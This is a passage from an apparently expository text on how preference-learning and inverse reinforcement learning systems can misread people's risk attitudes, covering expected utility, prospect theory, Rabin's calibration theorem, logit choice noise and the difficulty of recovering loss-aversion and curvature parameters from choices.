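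The reward model still assigns each answer a number, and training maximises the average of those numbers. The gaps between them depend on how reliably raters prefer one answer to another, which may have little to do with the gambles raters would accept. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a clear, correct answer about a drug dose to a clumsy but correct one, and 99% prefer it to an answer with a dangerous dose. With β at 1, the logit rule puts the clumsy answer 2.9 units below the clear one and the dangerous answer 4.6 units below it. Because 0.6 × 4.6 is less than 2.9, a system that maximises average reward would choose a 60% chance of the dangerous answer and a 40% chance of the clear one over the certainty of the clumsy one, even though no rater expressed that preference.

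### Caution that ends up in the values

When the data do include risky options, a learner that assumes expected utility can account for people's caution only by adjusting its estimates of how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose someone choosing routes for a delivery robot considers one collision with a pedestrian as bad as 100 seconds of delay. If a route has a 1% chance of a collision, expected utility implies that they should accept a detour of up to 1 second to avoid it. But a person with Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting function for losses treats 1% as about 4%, so they accept up to 4 seconds. (This ignores any curvature in how they value delay.) The learner infers that they consider a collision as bad as 400 seconds of delay.

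The mistake does no harm while the chance of a collision stays near 1%, because the learner and the person would accept the same detours, but it matters when the odds change. The same weighting function treats a 50% chance as about 45%, so the person would accept a detour of up to 45 seconds to avoid an even chance of a collision, while the learner would accept up to 200 seconds.

Tung and colleagues tested for this kind of error in their simulated robot, with synthetic users whose true values they had set. One user followed expected utility, another followed cumulative prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, and a third followed a stronger version of prospect theory, with a λ of 3 and more distorted probabilities. Each user compared pairs of robot actions. One learner assumed expected utility and estimated only the weights on the five features of an outcome, while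 the other estimated those weights and the prospect theory parameters together.

They then measured each learner's regret in new scenes, meaning the value lost by taking the learner's recommended action instead of the one the user would choose. The learner whose theory matched the user's had lower regret. With the prospect theory users, the prospect theory learner kept improving as it saw more comparisons, while the expected utility learner's regret stayed higher.

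The experiment shows that the distortion can be large enough to affect a robot's decisions, but not how large it is for people, because Tung and colleagues have not yet tested human subjects. Their prospect theory learner also had an advantage because it used the same formulas that generated the data, whereas a real person's choices would fit neither prospect theory nor expected utility exactly.

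### From small bets to large ones

Utility curvature causes a different problem when a learner sees only small bets and has to advise on large ones. Suppose Kate would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, which many people would find reasonable. Rabin (2000) shows in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that if she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, even a billion dollars.

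The result, known as Rabin's calibration theorem, assumes only that more wealth is better and that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. To see why it holds, we can choose the unit of utility so that losing $100 from her present wealth lowers Kate's utility by 1.

Kate refuses the bet, so winning $110 must be worth at most 1 to her. Because the curve flattens, the last $100 of that $110 is worth at most 10/11. If she were $110 richer, she would still refuse the bet, so the next $110 is also worth at most 10/11. The $110 after that is worth at most (10/11)², and so on. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … is 11, so no prize, however large, can be worth more than 11.

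Now take the losses. Losing a second $100 costs her at least 1, because the curve is steeper when she is poorer. If she had already lost $200, she would still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 must hurt at least as much as winning $110 would help. Those 110 dollars are worth at least 1/100 each on average, which means the third $100 costs at least 1.1. By the same reasoning, the cost of each further $100 rises by at least a tenth for every $200 she loses. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

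2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2,

which is more than any prize can make up for.

Even milder caution about small bets leads to absurd results. Under expected utility, someone who refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $105 at every level of wealth must also refuse to risk $2,000 on a coin flip for any prize. The argument also works if Kate refuses only below some level of wealth. Rabin calculates that someone who refuses the $105 bet whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000 would refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670 when their wealth is $340,000.

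Loss aversion can explain Kate's refusal without implying extreme caution about larger losses. If she counts gains and losses from her present wealth and values them in proportion to their size, her refusal shows only that her λ is above 1.1. With a λ of 2, she would risk $1,000 for any prize above $2,000. The two theories explain the same small refusal equally well, but a financial assistant that assumed expected utility would keep her out of almost any investment that could lose $1,000.

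They also differ on repeated bets. With a λ of 2.25, Kate would refuse a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, because the possible loss counts as $225. But she would take a hundred such bets together, which have an expected profit of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. The economist Paul Samuelson proved in 1963 that, under expected utility, anyone who would refuse the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the hundred.

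Data on large bets would prevent the absurd predictions, but the learner would still misinterpret Kate's choices on small bets. To fit her acceptance of good large bets, it needs a utility curve that is almost straight over a few hundred dollars. On that curve, she should usually accept the $110 bet. If she nearly always refuses it, the learner can only treat her steady preference as a run of mistakes, and it will lower β to make those mistakes more likely.

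A learner can escape the theorem by defining utility over the amounts won and lost instead of over total wealth. Economists dispute whether the result still counts as expected utility, but the learner then needs to know the reference point from which a person measures gains and losses. The theorem applies only to people who refuse small favourable bets, so it doesn't affect the 60% of Americans in Chapman and colleagues' survey who accepted a coin flip that lost money on average. For those it does affect, the problem may extend beyond money. *Rabin's Paradox for Health Outcomes* (2019) directly tests the underlying preferences in choices about health, and concludes that the paradox may have pervasive implications there too.

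### Carelessness that looks like a taste for risk

Noise can also be mistaken for an attitude to risk. Suppose someone chooses ten times between a coin flip for $100 and a sure amount, which rises from $10 to $100 in steps of $10. A person with a certainty equivalent of $36 takes the coin flip against $10, $20 and $30, and the sure amount the other seven times. Someone who answers at random takes the coin flip five times on average. An experimenter who only counts coin flips would estimate the random chooser's certainty equivalent at between $50 and $60, and would classify them as risk seeking because the coin flip's expected value is $50.

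If the sure amounts instead rise from $5 to $50 in steps of $5, the person with a certainty equivalent of $36 takes the coin flip seven times, and the random answerer still takes it five times. The random answerer's certainty equivalent now seems to be between $25 and $30, so they look more risk averse than the other person. The same random answering can therefore look like opposite attitudes to risk, depending on which amounts the experimenter chooses.

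Psychologists have often mistaken errors for attitudes to risk. Some studies found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse, and others found the opposite. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. People with lower scores made more errors, and the apparent link depended on whether errors in a given task looked like risk aversion or risk seeking. In most tasks, random choices look like risk seeking. They warn that anything else that increases errors, such as low attention or motivation, could create the same false link to risk aversion or risk seeking.

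A learner can avoid the mistake by estimating β separately for each person. Someone who answers at random takes the coin flip as often when the alternative is $90 as when it is $10, and no attitude to risk explains that pattern. But if the learner uses one β for everybody, it can account for differences between people only by adjusting their risk attitudes, and an assistant may then take more risks on behalf of a user who was tired or distracted.

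### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

The logit rule can model people's mistakes badly even if they make them at random. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) considers a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. The gamble has the higher expected value, $6.90, but anyone with an r above about 0.19 prefers the sure $5. The more risk averse people are, the less often they should choose the gamble. The table shows what the logit rule predicts when utility has the constant relative risk aversion form and β is 1.

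| Risk aversion r | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Predicted chance of choosing the gamble over $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 23% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% |

The rule's predictions make sense up to an r of about 0.75. Beyond that, it predicts that people will choose the gamble more often the less they value it. Someone with an r of 5 thinks the gamble is worth barely more than a dollar, yet the rule predicts that they will give up a sure $5 for it 44% of the time.

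The cause is the arbitrary unit of utility. As r rises, the standard formula shrinks the gaps between utilities. The sure $5 has 1.27 more units of expected utility than the gamble when r is 0.75, but only 0.22 more when r is 5. With β fixed, a smaller gap makes the predicted choices more random. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) notes that as risk aversion grows without limit, the expected utility of every lottery with finite stakes goes to zero, so the rule predicts that people choose all the options equally often.

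This makes r hard to recover. If someone takes the gamble a third of the time, their r could be about 0.32 or about 2, and repeating the question would not show which. If someone takes the sure $5 every time, the learner will estimate an r of about 0.75 however cautious they are, because that value makes the gamble least likely.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that as risk aversion r rises, the model eventually predicts that a person becomes more likely to choose the riskier of two gambles. This happens for every pair in which one gamble is riskier and neither is better at every level of risk aversion. The result holds for the usual one-parameter utility curves and for any noise added to each option's utility, as long as it is drawn independently from the same distribution, so it is not limited to the logit rule. Larger prizes can bring the turning point closer to the r at which the person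 is indifferent between the gambles. Adding a probability weighting function, as prospect theory does, generally does not fix the problem.

Their remedy is to put the noise in the risk attitude itself. In a random parameter model, a person's r varies a little from one choice to the next, and each time they pick whichever option is better for the r they have at that moment. They choose the gamble whenever this r is below 0.19, so

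P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(r − 0.19))),

where r is now the person's typical risk aversion and a larger k means that it varies less. With k at 2.5, the chance of choosing the gamble is 62% when r is 0, 32% when r is 0.5, 12% when r is 1 and 1% when r is 2. It always falls as r rises. The model needs one addition, because on its own it implies that people never choose an option that is worse for every possible r, and they sometimes do. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore allow a small chance that the person picks the wrong option by accident.

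They compared the two models on the choices of 253 Danish adults. For the whole group, the logit model estimated an r of 0.66 and the random parameter model 0.75. For the most cautious fifth, with the noise fitted separately, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. When they kept the noise, β, at the level estimated for the whole group, the random parameter estimate for the most cautious fifth was 1.92, but the logit estimate fell to 0.71, close to the 0.66 for the whole group.

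Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism but argue that it goes too far, because more risk aversion does not always mean a stronger preference for the safer option. Compare an even chance of $10 or $50 with a lottery that pays $10 half the time, $40 a quarter of the time and $60 a quarter of the time. A moderately risk-averse person prefers the first. An extremely risk-averse person thinks about little except the worst outcome, which is $10 with the same probability in both, so they barely care which they get and can reasonably be expected to choose almost at random. A random parameter model instead predicts that they will almost always choose the first, because its prediction depends on which option is better but not on how much better it is.

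Keffert and Schweizer prefer to measure the strength of a preference as the amount of money that would make the worse option as good as the better one. In the table's example, both prizes of the gamble would have to rise by $2.31 to match the sure $5 when r is 0.75, and by $3.87 when r is 5. This amount keeps growing with r, so a more cautious person is always less likely to gamble. When they fitted the ordinary logit model to the Danish data with one noise level for everyone, the individual estimates bunched together in a narrow range. With a separate noise level for each person, the estimates mostly agreed with those of the better-behaved models. Much of the problem therefore comes from using the same β for everyone, which a learner can avoid if it has enough choices from each person.

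### How much error can reward inference tolerate?

A learner's theory of choice will never be exactly right, so it matters how wrong it can be before the learned values are wrong too. Skalse and Abate study this question for inverse reinforcement learning. They assume unlimited data, so the learner finds a reward that fits the person's behaviour perfectly under its own theory. They ask whether this reward must rank all policies (rules for what to do in every situation) in the same order as the true reward does.

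They prove that a learner that applies the logit rule to the long-run value of each action is safe if its only error is a wrong β, but not if it makes any other kind of error. If the learner instead assumes that people always act optimally, no error is safe.

A wrong β is harmless here, though it distorted the estimates for the Danes, because Skalse and Abate's learner may choose any reward function. If its β is half the true value, it doubles all the rewards, which changes no ranking. A learner with a one-parameter utility curve can't rescale utility without also changing the curve's shape, so it has to change r instead.

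Skalse and Abate also consider a weaker standard, under which the learned reward only has to agree with the true one about which policies are best. The logit learner meets this standard whatever mistakes the person makes, as long as she takes the best actions most often. That condition holds for much ordinary carelessness, but not for loss aversion or probability weighting, if we regard them as mistakes. If Kate's true reward is the money she ends up with, and she refuses the $110 bet nine times out of ten, she takes the worse action most often.

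Skalse and Abate also prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each result, the error in the learned reward can reach at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they regard as very large. A person who overweights rare events acts much as if the odds differed from those the learner assumes, so a similar problem could well arise. The comparison is loose, however, because in prospect theory the weight on an outcome also depends on how it ranks among the others. Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory to future work.

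These results concern guarantees, so they show that large errors are possible for some reward functions but not that such errors are typical. One theorem shows that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward is robust to even tiny changes in what the person does. Its proof uses people who hardly care what happens, and Skalse and Abate concede that such people are probably rare. They also cite simulations by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the learned reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. This gives developers a reason to improve the model even if they can't perfect it.

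### The case for keeping the default

The first advantage of assuming expected utility plus noise is that the learner needs less data. Tung and colleagues' prospect theory learner had to estimate five parameters of risk attitude on top of the five feature weights. When the simulated user followed expected utility, the extra parameters made the learner more prone to fitting noise, and it did worse than the simpler one. Most real users will answer a few dozen questions at most, and with so little data a simple model that is slightly wrong can give better advice than a complicated one whose parameters are poorly estimated.

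A learner that assumes expected utility plus noise can also predict well with the wrong values. The learner that treated a collision as equivalent to 400 seconds of delay predicted every detour correctly as long as the chance of a collision stayed near 1%. Many systems work within a similarly narrow range of probabilities. Rabin himself calls expected utility useful and adequate for many purposes, including explaining why people insure against large losses.

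Assuming prospect theory instead is not always safer. At many of the probabilities that McGranaghan and colleagues tested, a learner that used the theory's standard parameters, rather than fitting them to the user, could do worse than one that assumed expected utility.

Keffert and Schweizer mention another attraction of the default, that it separates choices into preferences, which an adviser should act on, and errors, which it should ignore. But this separation is only as good as the theory behind it. The learner treats whatever a utility function can explain as a preference and everything else as an error, so it recorded a distorted probability as a value in the robot example and a steady preference as noise in Kate's case.

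A developer who keeps the default can avoid much of the damage by estimating β for each person and asking about risky options at the stakes and odds the system will face. Tung and colleagues point out that robot developers often show people a single, certain trajectory for each option. Showing people the range of possible results would at least give the learner some evidence about risk, whichever theory it used to interpret their answers.

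## Can a richer model tell the parts of a risk attitude apart?

A learner that assumes expected utility has to attribute all of a person's caution to the curve of their utility function, which leads to errors. Cumulative prospect theory can divide the same caution between a curved value function, distorted probabilities and loss aversion. This helps only if the learner can tell from the person's choices how much caution comes from each source, and often it can't, however many choices it sees.

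### One answer, several explanations

Suppose Kate values a 50% chance of $100 as much as a sure $42. She might follow expected utility with the utility function x^0.80, because half of 100^0.80 is about 42^0.80. Or she might value money in proportion to its amount and weight probabilities with the 1992 median γ of 0.61. A 50% chance then counts as 42%, so the gamble is worth $42 to her.

Loss aversion can produce the same answer. Suppose Kate values money in proportion to its amount and weighs outcomes by their actual probabilities, but treats the sure amount as already hers. To her, taking the lottery means an even chance of gaining another $58 or losing $42, so she is indifferent if her loss aversion, λ, is 58/42, or about 1.38.

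Asking Kate about a probability other than 50% would separate the three explanations. For a 10% chance of $100, her certainty equivalent should be about $5.60 if her utility is curved, $18.60 if she distorts probabilities, and $7.45 if she is loss averse. Changing only the prize would not separate them, because all three imply that the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance is 42% of the prize, whether the prize is $100 or $10,000.

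If she answers $18.60, probability weighting is the only one of the three that fits. But a fourth explanation fits just as well. Her value function could be the square root of money, with each decision weight equal to the square root of the old one, so that a 50% chance counts as 65% and a 10% chance as 43%. A 10% chance of $100 then has a value of 4.3, which is also the value of a sure $18.60. The two explanations agree at every other probability too. When a lottery pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing, the certainty equivalent is

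CE = X · w(p)^(1/α),

so a change in the weights can cancel out any change in α.

A learner that uses the 1992 weighting formula would reject the fourth explanation without any evidence from Kate, because that formula cannot give a 50% chance a weight above 50%. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses a more flexible formula by the economist Drazen Prelec, in which one parameter sets the height of the weighting curve and another sets its shape. With that formula, a learner can recover only the ratio of the height parameter to α from lotteries with a single prize.

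To separate the last two explanations, we need a lottery with two prizes, such as an even chance of $100 or $50. The table shows Kate's certainty equivalents under each explanation.

| Explanation of the $42 | 50% chance of $100 | 10% chance of $100 | Even chance of $100 or $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility x^0.80, no weighting | $42 | $5.60 | $74 |
| Proportional value, weighting with γ = 0.61 | $42 | $18.60 | $71 |
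| Proportional value, λ = 1.38, counting from the sure amount | $42 | $7.45 | $71 |
| Square-root value, higher weights | $42 | $18.60 | $80 |

What a learner can identify therefore depends on the questions asked. An experiment with only coin flips could not distinguish weighting from loss aversion in the table, because the two explanations make the same predictions for every coin flip between two prizes.

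If people count gains and losses from zero, estimating loss aversion (λ) also requires choices that mix the two. *Theory as data compression* leaves λ out of its model because none of its lotteries mixes gains with losses. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of every option equally and, as *Diminished Value Discrimination in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* points out, cancels out of the comparison. Under the logit choice rule, the only effect of a larger λ on these choices is to make them more consistent, because it widens the gaps in value. A learner that inferred λ from this consistency would mistake careful attention to losses for loss aversion.

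### Questions that isolate one part

One way to separate curvature from weighting is to hold the probability fixed and vary the prizes. *Dopaminergic Drug Effects on Probability Weighting during Risky Decision Making* does this with lotteries in which the chance of the better prize is always 2 in 6. The weight a person gives to that chance therefore has to explain all their answers.

Suppose Kate finds an even chance of $100 or nothing as good as $42 for certain, and an even chance of $100 or $50 as good as $71 for certain. If her value function is a straight line, both answers imply a weight of 0.42 on the better prize, since $71 is 42% of the way from $50 to $100. If her value function is a square root, the first answer implies a weight of 0.65 and the second 0.46. Of the two functions, only the straight line gives the same weight for both answers, provided she measures outcomes from zero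 and not from the sure amount. Once the experimenter knows the value function, a single certainty equivalent at any other probability is enough to calculate the weight of that probability, without assuming a weighting formula.

The trade-off method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced in 1996, measures the value function without estimating a weight at all. The experimenter picks two small amounts, say $10 and $20, and a starting prize of $50. Kate names the prize x₁ that would make an even chance of x₁ or $10 as good as an even chance of $50 or $20. For her, the better top prize exactly makes up for the worse bottom one:

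w(½)[v(x₁) − v(50)] = (1 − w(½))[v(20) − v(10)]

She then names the prize x₂ that makes an even chance of x₂ or $10 as good as an even chance of x₁ or $20. The right-hand side of the equation stays the same, so the step from x₁ to x₂ must be worth as much to her as the step from $50 to x₁. This holds whatever weight she gives to a 50% chance.

With a weight of 0.42 and a straight value function, her first three answers would be $64, $78 and $91, in equal steps of about $14. With the same weight and a square-root value function, they would be $79, $114 and $156, and the widening steps would show that the function is curved. But each answer becomes part of the next question, so a careless answer for x₁ distorts every later answer.

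### Loss aversion, curvature and the reference point

Mixed lotteries bring λ into play but do not isolate it. Suppose Kate's value function has the same exponent α for gains and losses, and she can win G or lose L on a coin flip. She accepts if G^α is greater than λL^α, which is the same as

G / L > λ^(1/α).

If she insists on at least $20 before she will risk $10, her λ is 2 if α is 1, 1.84 if α is 0.88, and 1.41 if α is 0.5. More coin flips of this kind would pin down the ratio of 2 but not λ. (The formula assumes that a 50% chance has the same weight for gains and losses. Any difference becomes part of λ.)

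Allowing different exponents for gains and losses makes the problem worse, because λ then depends on the unit of payment, as Walasek and Stewart point out in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*. With an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, someone with a λ of 2.25 in dollars has a λ of 1.42 in cents, even though their choices are the same. Most researchers, including Walasek and Stewart, avoid this by assuming equal exponents.

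A learner can separate λ from α by adding lotteries that contain only gains, which reveal α on their own. Chapman and colleagues used both kinds of question, plus lotteries with only losses, in the adaptive program for their American surveys. The program starts by treating every combination of a λ from 0.1 to 4.5 and an exponent from 0.2 to 1.7 as equally likely. After each answer, it updates those probabilities and picks the question expected to reveal the most about the two parameters. Someone who accepts a bad bet soon sees a worse one, so the program can distinguish a λ of 0.9 from a λ of 0.4 within 20 questions.

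In principle, people could answer dishonestly to steer such a program towards better bets. Chapman and colleagues cite evidence that even sophisticated participants don't seem to do this when researchers tell them it is possible.

The estimates appear to measure something lasting. When 2,000 people answered a ten-question version twice, about six months apart, their two values of λ correlated at 0.38, close to the 0.41 for risk aversion. Of those with a λ below 1 the first time, 71% had a λ below 1 the second time. People with a λ below 1 were also more likely to report recent gambling and held more of their assets in stocks, while the measures of risk aversion mostly did not predict such behaviour. That supports treating loss aversion as a separate part of a person's attitude to risk. Still, with a correlation of 0.38, the estimate for any one person could be far off, and the ten-question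 estimates are still biased towards the starting average of 2.3.

All these estimates depend on a reference point that the researchers assume. Suppose Kate refuses a coin flip to win $15 or lose $10, and she values gains and losses in proportion to their size. If she counts from what she has now, her refusal implies that her λ is above 1.5. If she counts from the extra $5 she had expected to leave with, winning is a gain of only $10, losing is a loss of $15 and refusing is a loss of $5. The same refusal then implies that her λ is above 2.

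Chapman and colleagues assume a reference point of zero, as most experimenters do. But they gave participants a stock of points before the questions with losses, and a participant who measured outcomes from before that gift would see no losses. They report that a model that assumes this fits the choices very poorly, and that other reference points still give much less loss aversion than earlier studies of students found. Their conclusion about the population is therefore fairly safe, even though an individual's λ can change with the assumed reference point.

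### How much can one person's choices reveal?

Even if the questions can separate the parts of a risk attitude in principle, one person may answer too few of them to do so in practice. Researchers check this with parameter recovery, in which they fit the model to simulated choices and compare the estimates with the parameters used to generate those choices.

Walasek and Stewart ran this test on one of the most popular ways to measure loss aversion, in which people accept or reject a series of coin flips. They made the task easy by fixing the exponents at 1 and using the same model to generate and fit the choices. Each simulated person answered 100 questions, with gains and losses from $2 to $20. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate fell below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%.

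The main difficulty comes from a parameter that many studies leave out, a person's readiness or reluctance to accept bets whatever the amounts. Suppose one person accepts a bet only if the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss, and another wants at least one and a half times the loss plus $5 for the trouble of gambling. For a possible loss of $10, both want $20. For losses between $6 and $14, their demands differ by at most $2, so they look alike if their answers are noisy. But for a possible loss of $100, the first would want $200 and the second $155.

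Leaving out the extra parameter makes λ look more precise without making it more accurate. When Walasek and Stewart removed it from models of real participants, the fit became significantly worse for 15% to 48% of them, depending on the experiment. Some of the reluctance to bet may come from the wording of the task. People are much more likely to choose a bet over a sure $0 than to "accept" the same bet, although the possible outcomes are the same.

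Asking more questions makes the estimates of λ more precise, but slowly. For a simulated person with a λ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 questions, 0.15 after 128 and 0.07 after 640. Walasek and Stewart consider even the last figure poor. It would be good enough for most practical purposes, but few users will answer 640 questions about coin flips. The error keeps shrinking as questions are added, which suggests that λ is identified in this simple model.

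High values of λ are especially hard to recover. For a possible win of $20, a person with a λ of 1 will risk up to $20 and a person with a λ of 2 up to $10, so they will choose differently on many bets. With a λ of 4 or 5, the limits are $5 and $4, so few bets will reveal the difference. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* finds that prospect theory's parameters are, more generally, easier to recover at some values than at others, in a pattern that depends on the design of the experiment.

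Poor estimates for individuals can still give a good average. In one of Walasek and Stewart's simulations, the estimates for 50 identical people had a standard deviation of 0.15, but their mean had a standard error of only 0.02. Poor estimates do much more harm to research that compares individuals. Walasek and Stewart also simulated studies that relate each person's λ to a measure of brain activity, with a true correlation of 0.65 and samples of 15 to 35 people. When λ was estimated from the coin flips, the median correlation fell to 0.10.

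The full version of prospect theory has more parameters, and more of them can compensate for one another. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* reports that Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers found the loss-aversion parameter, λ, hard to recover and its estimates correlated with the curvature for losses. Both parameters describe how people treat losses, so an error in one can hide an error in the other.

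The choice rule adds another overlap, between α and β. The gap in value between $100 and $50 is 26.3 if α is 0.88 but only 2.9 if α is 0.5, so β has to be about nine times as large at the lower α to make the choice equally reliable. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne warn in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* that such strong correlations make estimates harder to interpret. The Technical University of Munich's summary of their work, *Cognitive Modeling*, adds that suitable changes to the model can weaken these correlations.

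A common remedy is hierarchical estimation, which treats each person as a member of a population and pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Nilsson and colleagues recommended a version of it in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011), and *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports significantly more reliable estimates for individuals. But the improvement comes from information about other people. After ten questions, the method will describe Kate well if she resembles the average, but if she is unusual, it will make her look more typical than she is until she has answered many more.

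Walasek and Stewart object to a seemingly more direct remedy, adaptive programs that choose better questions. They cite evidence that the range of gains and losses on offer affects the estimate of λ, so two people with the same attitudes may get different estimates if they see different questions. Comparing people would then require giving everyone the same questions. The objection also affects a learner that serves only Kate, although comparisons with other people matter less there. If the bets she has just seen influence her answers, her λ in a questionnaire may differ from her λ when she chooses a pension.

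### What sequences of decisions reveal

Much of the behaviour a learner can observe consists of sequences of decisions, each affecting what happens next. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies whether such behaviour can reveal a person's attitude to risk. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice, in which each action brings some reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities.

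In their model, the learner is given the reward, such as the money earned at each step, and the person maximises the expected utility of the total. The learner has to infer the utility function U, which can be any continuous curve that rises with the total. The model is richer than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning because it separates the task from the attitude to risk, but it still assumes expected utility and has no probability weighting.

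Past winnings therefore affect choices. Suppose U is the square root of total earnings, and someone must choose between a sure €50 and an even chance of €150 or nothing. With no earnings so far, they take the €50, because its utility is 7.1 and the gamble's expected utility is 6.1. With €1,000 already earned, they gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is now 32.8, against 32.4 for the sure €50. If a learner's input included only the current state, the same person would appear to make opposite choices in the same situation, and the learner would have to treat the difference as noise.

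When outcomes are certain, U doesn't affect which choice is best, because the largest total has the highest utility under every rising curve. When outcomes involve chance, the learner can rule out some curves but usually not all. The remaining curves, under which the observed behaviour is optimal, form what Lazzati and Metelli call the feasible set.

An example adapted from one of their proofs shows how much these curves can differ. A person chooses a lottery with equal chances of $0, $25, $75 and $100 over an even chance of $25 or $75. If we set U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1, the choice reveals only that

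U(25) + U(75) ≤ 1.

A risk-neutral person fits, with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, because both lotteries have a mean of $50 and either choice is optimal. So does a person who cares about almost nothing except the $100, with utilities of 0.01 and 0.02. A learner that cannot tell which of them it has observed runs into trouble with three tasks:

- **Predicting.** Suppose the choice is now between the four-prize lottery and a 30% chance of $100. The risk-neutral person keeps the four-prize lottery, which gives a utility of 0.50 against 0.30. The person who wants the $100 switches, because the four-prize lottery gives them only 0.26. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such failures can occur when the probabilities change (Proposition 4.1) and when the rewards change (Proposition 4.2).
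- **Imitating.** A learner that settles on risk neutrality sees the original two lotteries as equally good, so it may choose the even chance of $25 or $75. For someone who wants the $100, that has a utility of 0.015 instead of 0.26. Proposition 4.3 establishes that optimising one feasible curve can lead to large losses under another, even in the environment where the learner observed the person.
- **Evaluating.** The even chance of $25 or $75 has a utility of 0.50 for one person and 0.015 for the other. Proposition 4.4 establishes that feasible curves can disagree this widely about how good a given way of behaving is.

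Like Skalse and Abate's results, these propositions show that large errors are possible, not that they are common. A learner that only needs to imitate a person can also avoid these errors simply by copying the person's actions, without working out why they chose them.

Observing the same person in several environments narrows the feasible set, because a curve has to fit the person's choices in all of them. Proposition 4.5 shows that only one U remains if the learner sees every optimal way of behaving for every possible set of probabilities and rewards, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. For example, some of these environments offer a choice between a sure $25 and a chance p of $100, and together they cover every possible p. The probability at which the person switches is U(25), and the same test works for any other amount. The proposition assumes that the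 person never makes a mistake and has the same U everywhere, so it describes what is possible in principle, not what a few weeks of observation would reveal.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the model by asking 15 members of their laboratory about a five-step game. Players begin on the second of four levels, and higher levels pay more. At each step they can take the level's standard pay, give up their pay for a one-third chance of moving up, or take double pay with a one-fifth chance of dropping down. Someone who always takes the standard pay earns €150, while one double payment at the top level is worth €1,000. The participants said what they would do in 33 situations, which differed in the level, the step and the money earned so far.

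Past winnings affected the choices of ten of the 15 participants, which the model allows for but standard inverse reinforcement learning does not. The sample is tiny and no money was at stake. The result also fits other theories, for example that people take more risks with money they have just won because they don't yet count it as their own.

In a follow-up analysis, Lazzati and Metelli measured how far each participant's plan fell short of the best one under several utility curves. The average shortfall was 28% with a straight line, 45% with a curve that implies risk seeking and 13% with the square root. They had also measured each participant's own utility curve with eight simple lottery questions, and those curves gave an average shortfall of 22%, worse than the square root applied to everyone. This may be partly because people don't carry their attitude to single lotteries over into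 a long game. But the measure also favours flat curves, because almost any plan looks nearly optimal for someone who barely cares which prize they get.

Two participants had a shortfall of no more than 1% under all four curves, including the one that implies risk seeking, so their answers contained almost no information about their attitude to risk. When Lazzati and Metelli used an algorithm to search for a curve that fit another participant, the curve it found depended on where the search began.

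### When the reward is unknown too

The game had an obvious reward, money, but a household robot or a driving assistant would have to learn both what the person values and how they feel about risk. Lazzati and Metelli describe learning both as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem and leave it open. Kate's booking at Restaurant B presents the same difficulty, because either her values or her attitude to risk could explain it.

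Choices without uncertainty could help, because U has no effect on them. A learner could first infer the reward from these choices, then infer U from risky ones. But hardly any everyday decisions are free of uncertainty, and the learner would need to know which ones are.

Earlier researchers made the joint problem manageable with stronger assumptions. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Majumdar and colleagues introduced risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning in 2017. They described a person's attitude with a coherent risk measure, one of a family of rules that includes judging an option by the average of its worst outcomes. They estimated it with the reward known and with it unknown, but only in environments where the same random events affect every action. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020) worked with ordinary Markov decision processes and a model based on prospect theory. Their method adjusts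 the parameters step by step until the model's choices resemble the person's, but it assumes that people ignore their past winnings.

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) simplifies the problem by starting from a finite list of candidate attitudes. The intended application is automated financial advice. Each candidate combines a measure of how bad each outcome is with a rule for how much extra weight bad outcomes get. In long-running tasks, it also includes a rate at which the person discounts the future. The learner designs a situation, the person picks their best action, and the learner lowers the weight of every candidate for which that action would have been a serious mistake.

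They prove that, under some technical conditions, any two candidates on the list imply different best actions in at least one situation. If the true attitude is on the list, even randomly designed questions will eventually identify it, and in their simulations well-chosen questions did so much faster.

A few questions can be enough when the list of possible explanations is short. Suppose it contains the first three explanations of Kate's $42 in the table above. The learner offers her a choice between a 10% chance of $100 and a sure $12, and only a person who distorts probabilities would take the lottery. If she takes the $12, offering the same lottery against a sure $6.50 separates curved utility from loss aversion.

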